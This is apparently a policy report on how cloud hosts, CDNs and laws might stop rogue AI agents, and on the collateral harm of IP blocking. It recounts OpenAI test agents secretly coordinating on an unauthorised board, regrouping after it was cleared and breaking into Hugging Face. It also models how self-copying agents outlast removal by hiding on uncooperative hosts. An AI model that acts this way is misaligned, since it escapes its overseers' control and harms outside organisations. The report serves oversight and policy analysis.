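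Displacement is the hardest of the three problems. If one country imposes these duties alone, customers can move to hosts elsewhere, as the targets of past takedowns usually did. Heim and colleagues want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that refused to join might lose access to advanced chips, though Heim and colleagues warn that this could hurt the American chip industry.

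The replies on privacy and splitting depend on size, and most agents are small. The booking agent's program could run on a server that costs a few dollars a month, and its operator could easily spread a thousand copies across ten hosts. A threshold high enough to protect ordinary customers' privacy would exclude these copies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal suits risks from large-scale training and deployment better than other AI risks. The proposal would help a government stop a company from serving a dangerous model to millions of people, but it would be much less useful against one customer's misbehaving agent.

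### The proposed identity checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud hosts. American hosts, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and tell the department when one trained a very large model (using more than 10²⁶ calculations). The government could have ordered hosts to restrict foreign accounts, or service to a whole country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have covered American customers, though Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identity checks to American developers of frontier models.

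Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, would invade privacy, and would make American hosts less competitive. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The other, which he had signed at the end of his first term, stayed in force, but no final rule appears to have followed. American hosts therefore still seem to decide mostly for themselves how carefully to check their customers.

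A KYC check would help only after investigators have traced an agent to a cloud account. It would then give them a name, but the name may be false. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that websites claimed to use AI to generate convincing photographs of fake identity documents. Still, the controls on Anthropic's models are a reason to want some checks, because a company that can't tell its customers apart may have to cut off all of them.

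### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test because the operator was a well-known company with every reason to stop it. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, summarises OpenAI's own account and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. With the two companies' announcements, it gives this sequence:

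- In May, agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages on a board it had not authorised.
- On 5 July OpenAI's security staff responded to an incident and cleared the board in the process.
- By 8 July the agents had set up another board. They went on to break into Hugging Face.
- Between 13 and 15 July Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it.
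- On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

METR found that 1,206 agents had used the boards, sending more than 70,000 messages, and that more than 700 had taken part in the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. If the break-in began after the agents regrouped, it went undetected for at most a week.

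Nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the operator. The public learned of its role six to eight days after Hugging Face detected the attack, based on the date PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* gives for OpenAI's announcement. The two companies may have known earlier.

Hugging Face removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. These steps protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. OpenAI could stop the agents, and it later scaled back its research for a time and monitored its agents more closely.

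OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. Its August report says the staff who responded on 5 July did not know that the board existed. Three weeks before that report, two of its researchers told a security conference that OpenAI discovered the board in early July and shut it down at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). In the report's version, OpenAI disrupted the agents by accident, while in the researchers' version it knew about the board and thought that closing it was enough. Either way, OpenAI closed the board but left the agents running, and they were communicating again within days.

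A KYC check would have made no difference, because OpenAI's identity was already known. A cloud host could not easily have spotted the problem, because AI companies normally do heavy computing. A hostile operator would have been harder to deal with, because finding the operator would not have ended the attack. The authorities would have needed the cloud host to switch off the machines.

### When some hosts never act

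The July agents ran under one company's control. An agent that copied itself to many hosts would be harder to stop. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much stopping it would depend on the least cooperative hosts.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies running. Each day the copies start new ones at a rate of 0.5 per copy, and hosts find and remove 60% of the copies that were already running. After the first day there are 1,000 + 500 − 600 = 900 copies, and at these rates the population shrinks by 10% a day.

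If a fifth of the copies always sit with hosts that never act, the average removal rate falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even though the other hosts remove copies as fast as before. The population then changes by 0.5 − 0.48 = +0.02, so it grows by 2% a day. At these rates, the population grows whenever more than a sixth of the copies are out of reach.

Even this is too optimistic, because the share of copies on inactive hosts would rise above a fifth as other hosts removed theirs. If a fifth of all new copies go to inactive hosts and stay there, these hosts end up with half the population. The average removal rate then falls to 0.3, and the population grows by 20% a day.

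| Assumption | Daily change | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All hosts act | −10% | 42 |
| A fifth of copies are always with inactive hosts | +2% | 1,811 |
| A fifth of new copies go to inactive hosts and stay there | +2% at first, rising to +20% | About 152,000 |

With these assumptions, even a tiny share of new copies going to inactive hosts would eventually make the population grow, because nothing ever removes those copies. Faster removal by the other hosts would only delay the growth.

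The model leaves out several things that would help defenders. Copies need computers, which someone has to pay for or steal. Hosts that took no action against the agent would run out of capacity, and other networks could refuse their traffic, as they did with the hosting company McColo. Hosts could also learn to recognise the agent and remove it faster, and suspending one account might remove hundreds of copies. If all the copies called the same hosted model, its developer could stop them all at once, even if the hosts did nothing.

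It also leaves out things that would help the agent, such as copies learning to hide or moving when a host starts to investigate. And a count of copies doesn't measure harm, since one copy inside a hospital's network may do more harm than a thousand idle ones.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the US government order shutdowns. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It would bind a company that meets three tests:

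- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill would require these companies to be able to stop the model from responding, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It therefore covers several of the five kinds of shutdown, but only for companies that control the system.

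The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which require no minimum harm, include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last definition could cover the booking agent's unwanted tickets, though any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

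A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to DHS would not pause the order. Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

The bill has no separate category for cloud hosts. A host that only rents out machines probably isn't covered, because its customers operate the AI systems. A cloud company that sells access to a frontier model through its own service could be covered if it earned enough from the model. A lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. But DHS would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after, so it could try to extend the bill to more companies.

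The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied. The reporting deadline is also long. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, while in July only 13 days passed between the agents' regrouping and OpenAI's public announcement.

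In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it does not pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the standards would explain how to keep an inventory of agents, verify who built and runs each one, watch for agents that exceed their limits, and revoke their access at any time.

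The bill can take effect without an incident. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The sponsors' description includes no special duties for cloud hosts and no power to order a host to switch off a customer's machines, though a host could be affected if it sells services to the government.

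Gottheimer compared the bill to car registration, saying it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). That overstates what a mostly voluntary standard can do. The standard would help a hospital identify the agents on its network, but an attacker would have no reason to follow it. On 21 September, Gottheimer was still urging Congress to "get back to work and get this done".

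### Do the bills settle who can stop what?

The Kill Switch Act's supporters say it would fill a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Lieu argues that the government also needs clear authority and a process for ordering a shutdown. Without such a process, officials would have to improvise in an emergency. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and ended up cutting off Americans as well.

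In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

The Kill Switch Act is clearer about who can order a shutdown than about what to shut off or when. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists options from suspending one account to shutting down a whole system, but leaves the choice to DHS and requires only that it be proportionate. DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders. The criticism is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, because the bill's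 definition of loss of control could cover anything from a catastrophe to a mistake in booking a flight.

A more practical problem, according to Colgan and colleagues, is that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. If OpenAI's agents are running on OpenAI's machines, an order to OpenAI may be enough. If someone has stolen a model or downloaded an open-weight one, DHS would need to find the machines it runs on and get the companies that run them to act. The Kill Switch Act would not require a host to act if it only rents out machines.

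## How much lawful activity does infrastructure blocking catch?

A host that switches off a machine also cuts off everyone else using it. Blocking an internet address carries the same risk. Blocking lawful sites or users along with the target is called collateral blocking, and researchers have measured it in Italy and Spain.

### Why one address can serve thousands of sites

To open a website, a browser looks up the site's IP address, connects to it, and sends the site's name in a field called the Server Name Indication. One address can therefore serve many sites, and an internet provider that blocks the address blocks them all.

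Fewer than 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains have an IP address to themselves, according to *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues. Among the million most popular domains, only 9% do. Van der Sar's *Study*, an article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak, reports from the same paper that the ten most crowded addresses together serve more than 80 million domains. One of the paper's four researchers works for Cloudflare, which has an interest in the subject.

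How much lawful activity a block disrupts depends on the address. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined addresses on security blocklists and found that almost half hosted a single domain. Blocking such an address harms no other site, but blocking a content delivery network's address can disrupt thousands.

Providers can instead read the site's name as the browser sends it and block only that site. But a newer technique, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name from providers, and rights holders cite this as a reason to block IP addresses.

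Visitors also share addresses. Habib and colleagues found that 5% of visitors' addresses sent 55% of the web requests they studied. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Richter, 2026) reports that less than 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of a large CDN's traffic, and that such sharing is growing. Some of the shared addresses belonged to proxy services on cloud networks, and traffic from a hosted agent platform can look the same to a website.

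Suppose 50,000 people shop for flights through one agent platform on a Saturday, and one of them is testing stolen cards. If the airline blocks the platform's address range or its Web Bot Auth key, it turns away the other 49,999. The airline could use Cloudflare's Hashed User ID to block just the card tester, but only if that person had logged in. A host that suspends a travel start-up's cloud account likewise cuts off all the start-up's customers.

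### Italy's Piracy Shield

Piracy Shield is a platform that Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, began using in February 2024 against illegal streams of live football. Rights holders enter the IP addresses and domain names they want blocked, along with evidence. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block them, and neither AGCOM nor the providers check the request first. The deadline is short because a pirated stream of a match is worth little once the match ends.

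The platform's first major error came within weeks. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues) reports that blocking one Cloudflare address cut Italians off from more than 40,000 websites.

On the evening of 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive and YouTube both rely on, for blocking. Providers blocked it, and the two services stopped working in Italy for several hours. Some effects lasted through the next day because computers had stored the blocked result. The rights holder had named the wrong target; a shared address was not the cause, because the block was by domain name. A brief check by anyone who recognised the domain would probably have prevented the error.

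AGCOM does not publish its list of blocks, so Sommese and colleagues reconstructed it from a list leaked online. They checked the entries against websites where people can look up whether an address is blocked. This gave them 10,918 addresses and about 42,650 domain names. They then searched internet address records for other sites that depended on the same addresses or names.

In June 2025 they found 7,114 such site names, of which 1,931 still responded. The researchers opened each one and judged that 617 were related to streaming, 510 were unrelated, and 804 were impossible to classify. The 510 unrelated sites included those of a car mechanic, a convent and several shops. Blocks on IP addresses had affected 508 of them. The researchers also found 665 other unrelated sites that blocks had affected earlier.

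These counts are low estimates because they leave out sites that no longer responded or that the researchers couldn't classify. They also cover only websites, although a block can interrupt email too. A Portuguese hosting company lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked its supplier for a new IP address, without learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

The blocks last a long time. About 99% of the addresses on the list were still blocked, and the affected sites had been on a blocked address or name for about 320 days on average. Pirates move on, and the next user of the address inherits the block. Sommese and colleagues found 453 addresses that were offered for rent after Piracy Shield had blocked them, and 451 were still blocked.

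Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they have to discover it first, and lifting it can take up to five days.

It is unclear whether Piracy Shield reduces piracy. A traffic analysis at the University of Padua suggested that it may, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*. However, Sommese and colleagues found that 61% of the 6,630 blocked domain names for which they had address records later pointed to at least one IP address that was not on the blocklist. AGCOM has nonetheless extended the scheme to films and television series and fined Cloudflare for not complying with it.

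### Football matches in Spain

Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked IP addresses during football matches to stop pirate streams. Many of these streams use Cloudflare, so the blocks regularly include addresses that lawful sites share. LaLiga, the country's top professional league, and Telefónica's television business obtained the court order for the blocks in Barcelona in December 2024. Telefónica's own internet service is among the providers that must obey it.

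The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks from January to June 2026. The main test in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compared connections made by volunteers in Spain with connections from Germany. OONI counted an address as blocked on a Spanish network if more than 90% of attempts failed there within an hour and fewer than 1% failed from Germany. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

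The blocks affected 554,507 of those domains, or about 6%, at some point. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. About 90% of the affected domains used Cloudflare, and one address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo, Italy.

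These figures count domains, not people who failed to reach a page. Many of the domains probably have few Spanish visitors, and a domain counts even if one provider blocked it for one hour. The total also includes the pirate sites. But OONI could detect blocks only on addresses its volunteers tested, so it may have missed some. Cloudflare paid for part of the research, and LaLiga disputes its method.

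The Spanish blocks affect far more sites than the Italian ones but for much less time, since most providers start them shortly before kick-off and lift them soon after the match. In 2023 a discussion paper from the European Union's intellectual property office recommended limiting blocks to the live event and excluding addresses known to be used for shared hosting. Spain's blocks generally follow the first recommendation but not the second.

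People caught by a block have trouble finding out why. When the owner of an affected site asked Vodafone about it in February 2026, the company replied that it had no effective or guaranteed way to prevent collateral damage or to tell users the real reason for a block (Insider Sport, 2026). Van der Sar reports in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that in November the blocks even hit the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet brand.

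### The league's case and the court rulings

LaLiga estimates that illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs €600 to €700 million a year. It says it notifies the companies carrying a stream before asking providers to block anything. Piracy Monitor's *Spain* cites a study by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which only 11% of these notices led to the suspension of the stream. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* reports LaLiga's claims that 38% of the piracy of its matches in May 2025 went through Cloudflare and that blocking has cut piracy by at least 40%. The league accuses Cloudflare of using its lawful customers as a shield by putting them on the same IP addresses as pirates.

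LaLiga is right that Cloudflare decides which customers share an address and could stop serving a pirate site without affecting the others, but the lawful sites suffer for a decision they did not make. OONI's measurements and the loss of Movistar's forum are hard to reconcile with LaLiga's description of its blocking as "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services". The 40% reduction is the league's own figure, and it may not account for viewers who switched to a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic around a local block.

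Spanish courts have mostly let the blocks continue without deciding how much damage they do. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, asked the Barcelona court to annul its order. The court refused in March 2025, before OONI's measurements existed. It said they had not proved or quantified any damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*.

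On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal, finding that it lacked the special constitutional significance the law requires. The court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. It reportedly turned down an appeal by Cloudflare too (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). A proposal to end the blocks had failed in a committee of Spain's Congress in October 2025.

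A court in Córdoba was more receptive to the technical objections. LaLiga had asked it to fine NordVPN for not carrying out an order to block pirate streams. NordVPN presented evidence that the pirates' addresses changed within hours and that blocking them would cut off thousands of lawful sites. In May 2026 the court refused to fine NordVPN, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN wins crucial legal battle in Spain over La Liga piracy fines*, though the main case is still open.

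### Russia and Telegram

Russia's attempt to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018 involved far more addresses than either football scheme, and it failed. Telegram had refused to give the security service the means to read users' messages. On 16 April the regulator, Roskomnadzor, told internet providers to block it. Telegram moved much of its traffic to Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Roskomnadzor responded by blocking large ranges of the two companies' addresses.

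Within about a week, Roskomnadzor had blocked between 18 and 20 million addresses. Online shops, games and some Google services stopped working for many Russians. Telegram stayed reachable for most of its users because it could send new addresses to their phones faster than Roskomnadzor could block them. Roskomnadzor began to unblock addresses within weeks and lifted the ban on Telegram in June 2020.

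An operator who wanted to keep a harmful agent running could use the same tactic, moving it to a new cloud address whenever someone blocked the old one. The host would then assign each abandoned address to another customer.

### When most blocks are wrong

A company can avoid blocking others who share an agent's infrastructure by judging each session on its behaviour. But if harmful sessions are rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly lawful ones, as with the canary searches.

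Suppose a CDN handles 10 million agent sessions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the detector is a good one. If the CDN blocks every session the detector flags, the day looks like this:

| | Sessions | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Lawful | 9,999,000 | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

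The CDN blocks 50,985 sessions, of which 990 (about 2%) are harmful, so it blocks about 50 lawful sessions for every harmful one.

Catching more harmful sessions would hardly help, because the detector misses only ten. The CDN would have to cut the share of lawful sessions it wrongly flags from 0.5% to about 0.01% to make half of its blocks correct.

The result also depends on where the CDN uses the detector. On a login page under attack, perhaps 1 session in 100 is harmful. About two-thirds of the sessions the same detector flags would then be harmful, so a company can reasonably block more readily during an attack.

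The CDN might not notice its mistakes. It can report all 50,985 blocked sessions as stopped attacks, while most of the people it turned away go elsewhere.

### Slowing or challenging instead of blocking

A wrong flag does less harm if the response is mild. Suppose a lawful user who gets blocked loses 20 minutes finding another way to do the task. The CDN could instead send the user's phone a request to confirm what the agent is doing, which takes 10 seconds. Assume this challenge stops 80% of the harmful sessions the detector flags, and that 2% of lawful users fail it and still lose the 20 minutes. A third option is to delay every flagged session by five seconds.

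| Response to a flag | Harmful sessions stopped | Lawful sessions refused | Time lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 990 | 49,995 | 16,665 hours |
| Challenge | 792 | About 1,000 | About 470 hours |
| Delay of five seconds | 0 | 0 | About 70 hours |

With these assumptions, the challenge saves lawful users about 97% of the time they would lose to blocking, but it lets 198 more harmful sessions through. At about 50 wrong blocks for each correct one, and 20 minutes lost to each wrong block, lawful users lose about 17 hours for every harmful session that blocking stops. That loss is small compared with the harm of an intruder reaching a hospital's records, but large compared with the harm of a program copying a few hundred web pages.

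Delays are most useful against agents that need many attempts. If a content delivery network adds five seconds to each password guess, a program that made 100 guesses a second can make only 12 a minute, unless it spreads the guesses over many accounts or addresses. A delay doesn't stop a single fraudulent payment, which still goes through five seconds later.

Slowing traffic can also affect the wrong sites. In March 2021 Russia slowed Twitter by slowing traffic to sites whose names contained "t.co", Twitter's short web address. The rule also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com, whose names contain the same four characters, until the authorities corrected it.

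A challenge in effect blocks lawful users who can't pass it. CAPTCHAs, which bots now solve better than people do, have long been a barrier for disabled people. In 2009, Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested ten popular audio CAPTCHAs with 89 blind web users, who succeeded only 43% of the time. Unusual software can also cause trouble. In early 2025, users of Pale Moon, a browser with a small following, reported that Cloudflare's automatic checks locked them out of many websites.

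### Lawful users whom filters already turn away

No one seems to have published a count of how many lawful users of AI agents are blocked by filters. The best evidence is about other people who reach websites in unusual ways.

Websites have for years blocked users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses by sending their traffic through shared relays. In 2016 Khattak and colleagues found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users or gave them a reduced service. In many cases the sites were reacting to abuse by other people on the same relays. Customers of a shared agent platform can likewise be blocked because of what other customers do.

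The risk that agent filters pose to disabled people is easy to see but poorly documented. Someone who can't use a booking page with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, may rely on an agent to book. If the site bans agents, as United Airlines did, that person may lose a practical way to book online, while most other customers lose only a convenience. A filter can't exempt disabled users unless it can identify them, and many people would not want to tell every website about a disability.

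Archivists have already lost access to some sites. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that keeps copies of web pages, to saving Reddit's home page. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its content from the archive's copies. The limit was aimed at those companies, but it also stops the archive from saving Reddit discussions for future historians.

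Restrictions on crawlers affect researchers in a similar way. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind C4, a large public collection of text for training AI, and found that within a year the most actively maintained sites had put more than a quarter of their text off limits to crawlers. The restrictions they examined often made no exception for academic work. Because robots.txt is only a request, a company can ignore it and still collect material that a university loses by complying.

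## What happens when countries give intermediaries conflicting orders?

Large infrastructure intermediaries have customers in almost every country and receive orders from many governments. An order that is lawful in one country may be unenforceable or even illegal to obey in another. An order can also affect a country that had no say in it. Spain's blocks on pirated football streams, for example, stopped people in Spain from opening the Australian Senate's website.

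### What the law asks of intermediaries

Much of the law on intermediaries consists of safe harbours, which shield a company from liability for its customers' acts if it meets set conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has one for each of three kinds of service:

- A mere conduit carries information without choosing who receives it or changing it. Internet providers belong here, and the Act's preamble adds DNS resolvers, domain registrars and certificate authorities. A conduit keeps its protection even if it knows what it is carrying.
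- A caching service makes temporary copies to speed up delivery, as a CDN does. It has to remove a copy promptly once it learns that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
- A hosting service stores information for a customer, as a cloud host does. Once it learns of illegal activity or content, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly against it.

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from making intermediaries monitor all their customers. Courts and regulators can still order an intermediary to end a particular infringement if national law or another EU law gives them the power to do so.

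In the United States, an intermediary's legal protection depends on the type of claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops most lawsuits that treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post, but not copyright claims or federal prosecutions. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects providers that meet several conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that one condition is a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

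Cox Communications, an American internet provider, lost that protection because it had no reasonable policy of this kind. Record companies had sent it notices about subscribers who downloaded music illegally, but Cox continued to serve known repeat offenders. The companies sued in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court agreed that Cox was liable because it kept supplying internet access to people it knew would infringe.

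On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The DMCA did not help the record companies, because its safe harbour is only a defence, and failing to qualify for it does not make a provider liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA.

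A cloud host in the United States can therefore probably keep serving a customer whose agent copies films, even after the studios complain. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to also make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringements. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that defendants will try to extend the decision to trademarks. Hacking and fraud have their own rules about accomplices, but the court has been cautious there too. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it ruled that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing ordinary services that terrorists used.

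These rules fit an agent's actions badly because legislators wrote them for content. If a host learns that a customer's server is guessing passwords, the host probably must act to keep its protection under the DSA, because the DSA refers to "illegal activity". But the DSA protects the host from liability for information it stores, and the harm here comes from running a program. The rules fit a model developer even less well, since its model generates the agent's next action instead of storing something a user wrote. Payment networks don't fit any of the DSA's three classes.

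### Whom the EU's AI Act binds

The EU AI Act puts few duties on infrastructure companies. It mainly binds providers, which develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use an AI system in their work. Importers and distributors have lesser duties. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or people there use the output.

In the flight example, the start-up that built the agent and the developer of the model are both providers. A travel agency that used the agent to serve its customers would be a deployer, but the traveller would not, because the Act exempts personal use.

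A company that only rents out servers or filters traffic has none of these roles, though it can take one on by selling its own AI system. Companies whose tools or services become part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. This narrower duty could apply to some cloud services. The AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged, and it does not require hosts or CDNs to identify agents or shut them down.

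### An order with worldwide effect

Few laws address AI agents, so the best guide to conflicts between countries is how courts have treated other online services. The dispute behind *Google v. Equustek* began in 2011, when Equustek, a small British Columbia company that made networking devices for industrial machines, sued a former distributor, Datalink. Equustek accused Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored the court's orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

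Equustek then asked Google for help. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its sales to new pages. In 2014 a judge in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results everywhere. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. It reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not work, because buyers abroad would still find Datalink, and so would Canadians who used another version of Google. Google could ask the court in British Columbia to change the order if obeying it meant breaking another country's law.

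Google went to a federal court in California, where Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 a judge there found that the order conflicted with Section 230 and barred Equustek from enforcing it in the United States. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, but in 2018 the court there refused to change its order. American law did not require Google to list Datalink's sites, so Google could leave them out without breaking the law in either country.

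The same reasoning would apply to most shutdown orders. If a Canadian court told a model developer to cut off an agent worldwide, the developer could usually do so without breaking another country's law. But the strictest country would then set the rule for everyone. If a government banned agents that collect criticism of its leaders and could enforce the ban worldwide, people in freer countries would lose those agents too.

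### One country's rule for a global network

Italy asked for less than Canada did, but its order still led to a dispute over how a global network should work. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a free DNS resolver that looks up web addresses for users around the world. In February 2025 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, ordered Cloudflare to stop resolving the domain names on its Piracy Shield blocklist and to stop routing traffic to the listed IP addresses.

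Cloudflare did not comply, and in January 2026 AGCOM notified it of a €14.2 million fine. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against it. According to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*, Cloudflare said it was "impossible" to filter its resolver without hurting performance, but AGCOM disagreed. Cloudflare also threatened to remove all its servers from Italian cities, as Brodkin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare defies Italy’s Piracy Shield, won’t block websites on 1.1.1.1 DNS*.

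Cloudflare argues, in Nemeroff and Terrell's *Standing up for the open Internet*, that Piracy Shield protects large rights holders at the expense of the wider internet. Massimiliano Capitanio, another AGCOM commissioner, told Il Sole 24 Ore that its measures are "targeted and proportionate", which is hard to accept after it blocked Google Drive.

Cloudflare appealed in March 2026, arguing that only the Portuguese authority could act against it because its EU seat is in Portugal, and that AGCOM had given it no chance to respond before issuing the order. The regional administrative court in Rome rejected all of Cloudflare's challenges, as Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the judgment to 24 June, though the Italian press reported it only in mid-July. Cloudflare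 then said it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. It maintains that Piracy Shield conflicts with the DSA, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

French courts have reached different results on Cloudflare's DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1. In a case brought by the broadcaster Canal+, a Paris court accepted that Cloudflare blocks pirate sports sites through its CDN but not through the resolver, and it refused to impose penalties. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026) reported this in October.

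In July, France's Council of State upheld an order to block 19 web addresses linked to Russian media under EU sanctions. The order covered people in France who use Cloudflare's resolver. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* explains that the French regulator sent the order to Cloudflare's Lisbon office, the company's legal representative under the DSA, but based it on French law and the sanctions. EU DisinfoLab doubts the order will achieve much, since few people in France use this resolver and they can easily switch to another.

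Cloudflare can filter, because it already offers optional versions of its resolver that block malware or adult sites. Filtering by country is harder, because the resolver would need a separate list for each government and a way to tell where each user is. A model developer would have the same problem if countries banned different uses of agents. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

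### Sanctions felt abroad

A government can also affect people abroad by giving orders to its own companies. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes in The Hague. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies from serving the people listed.

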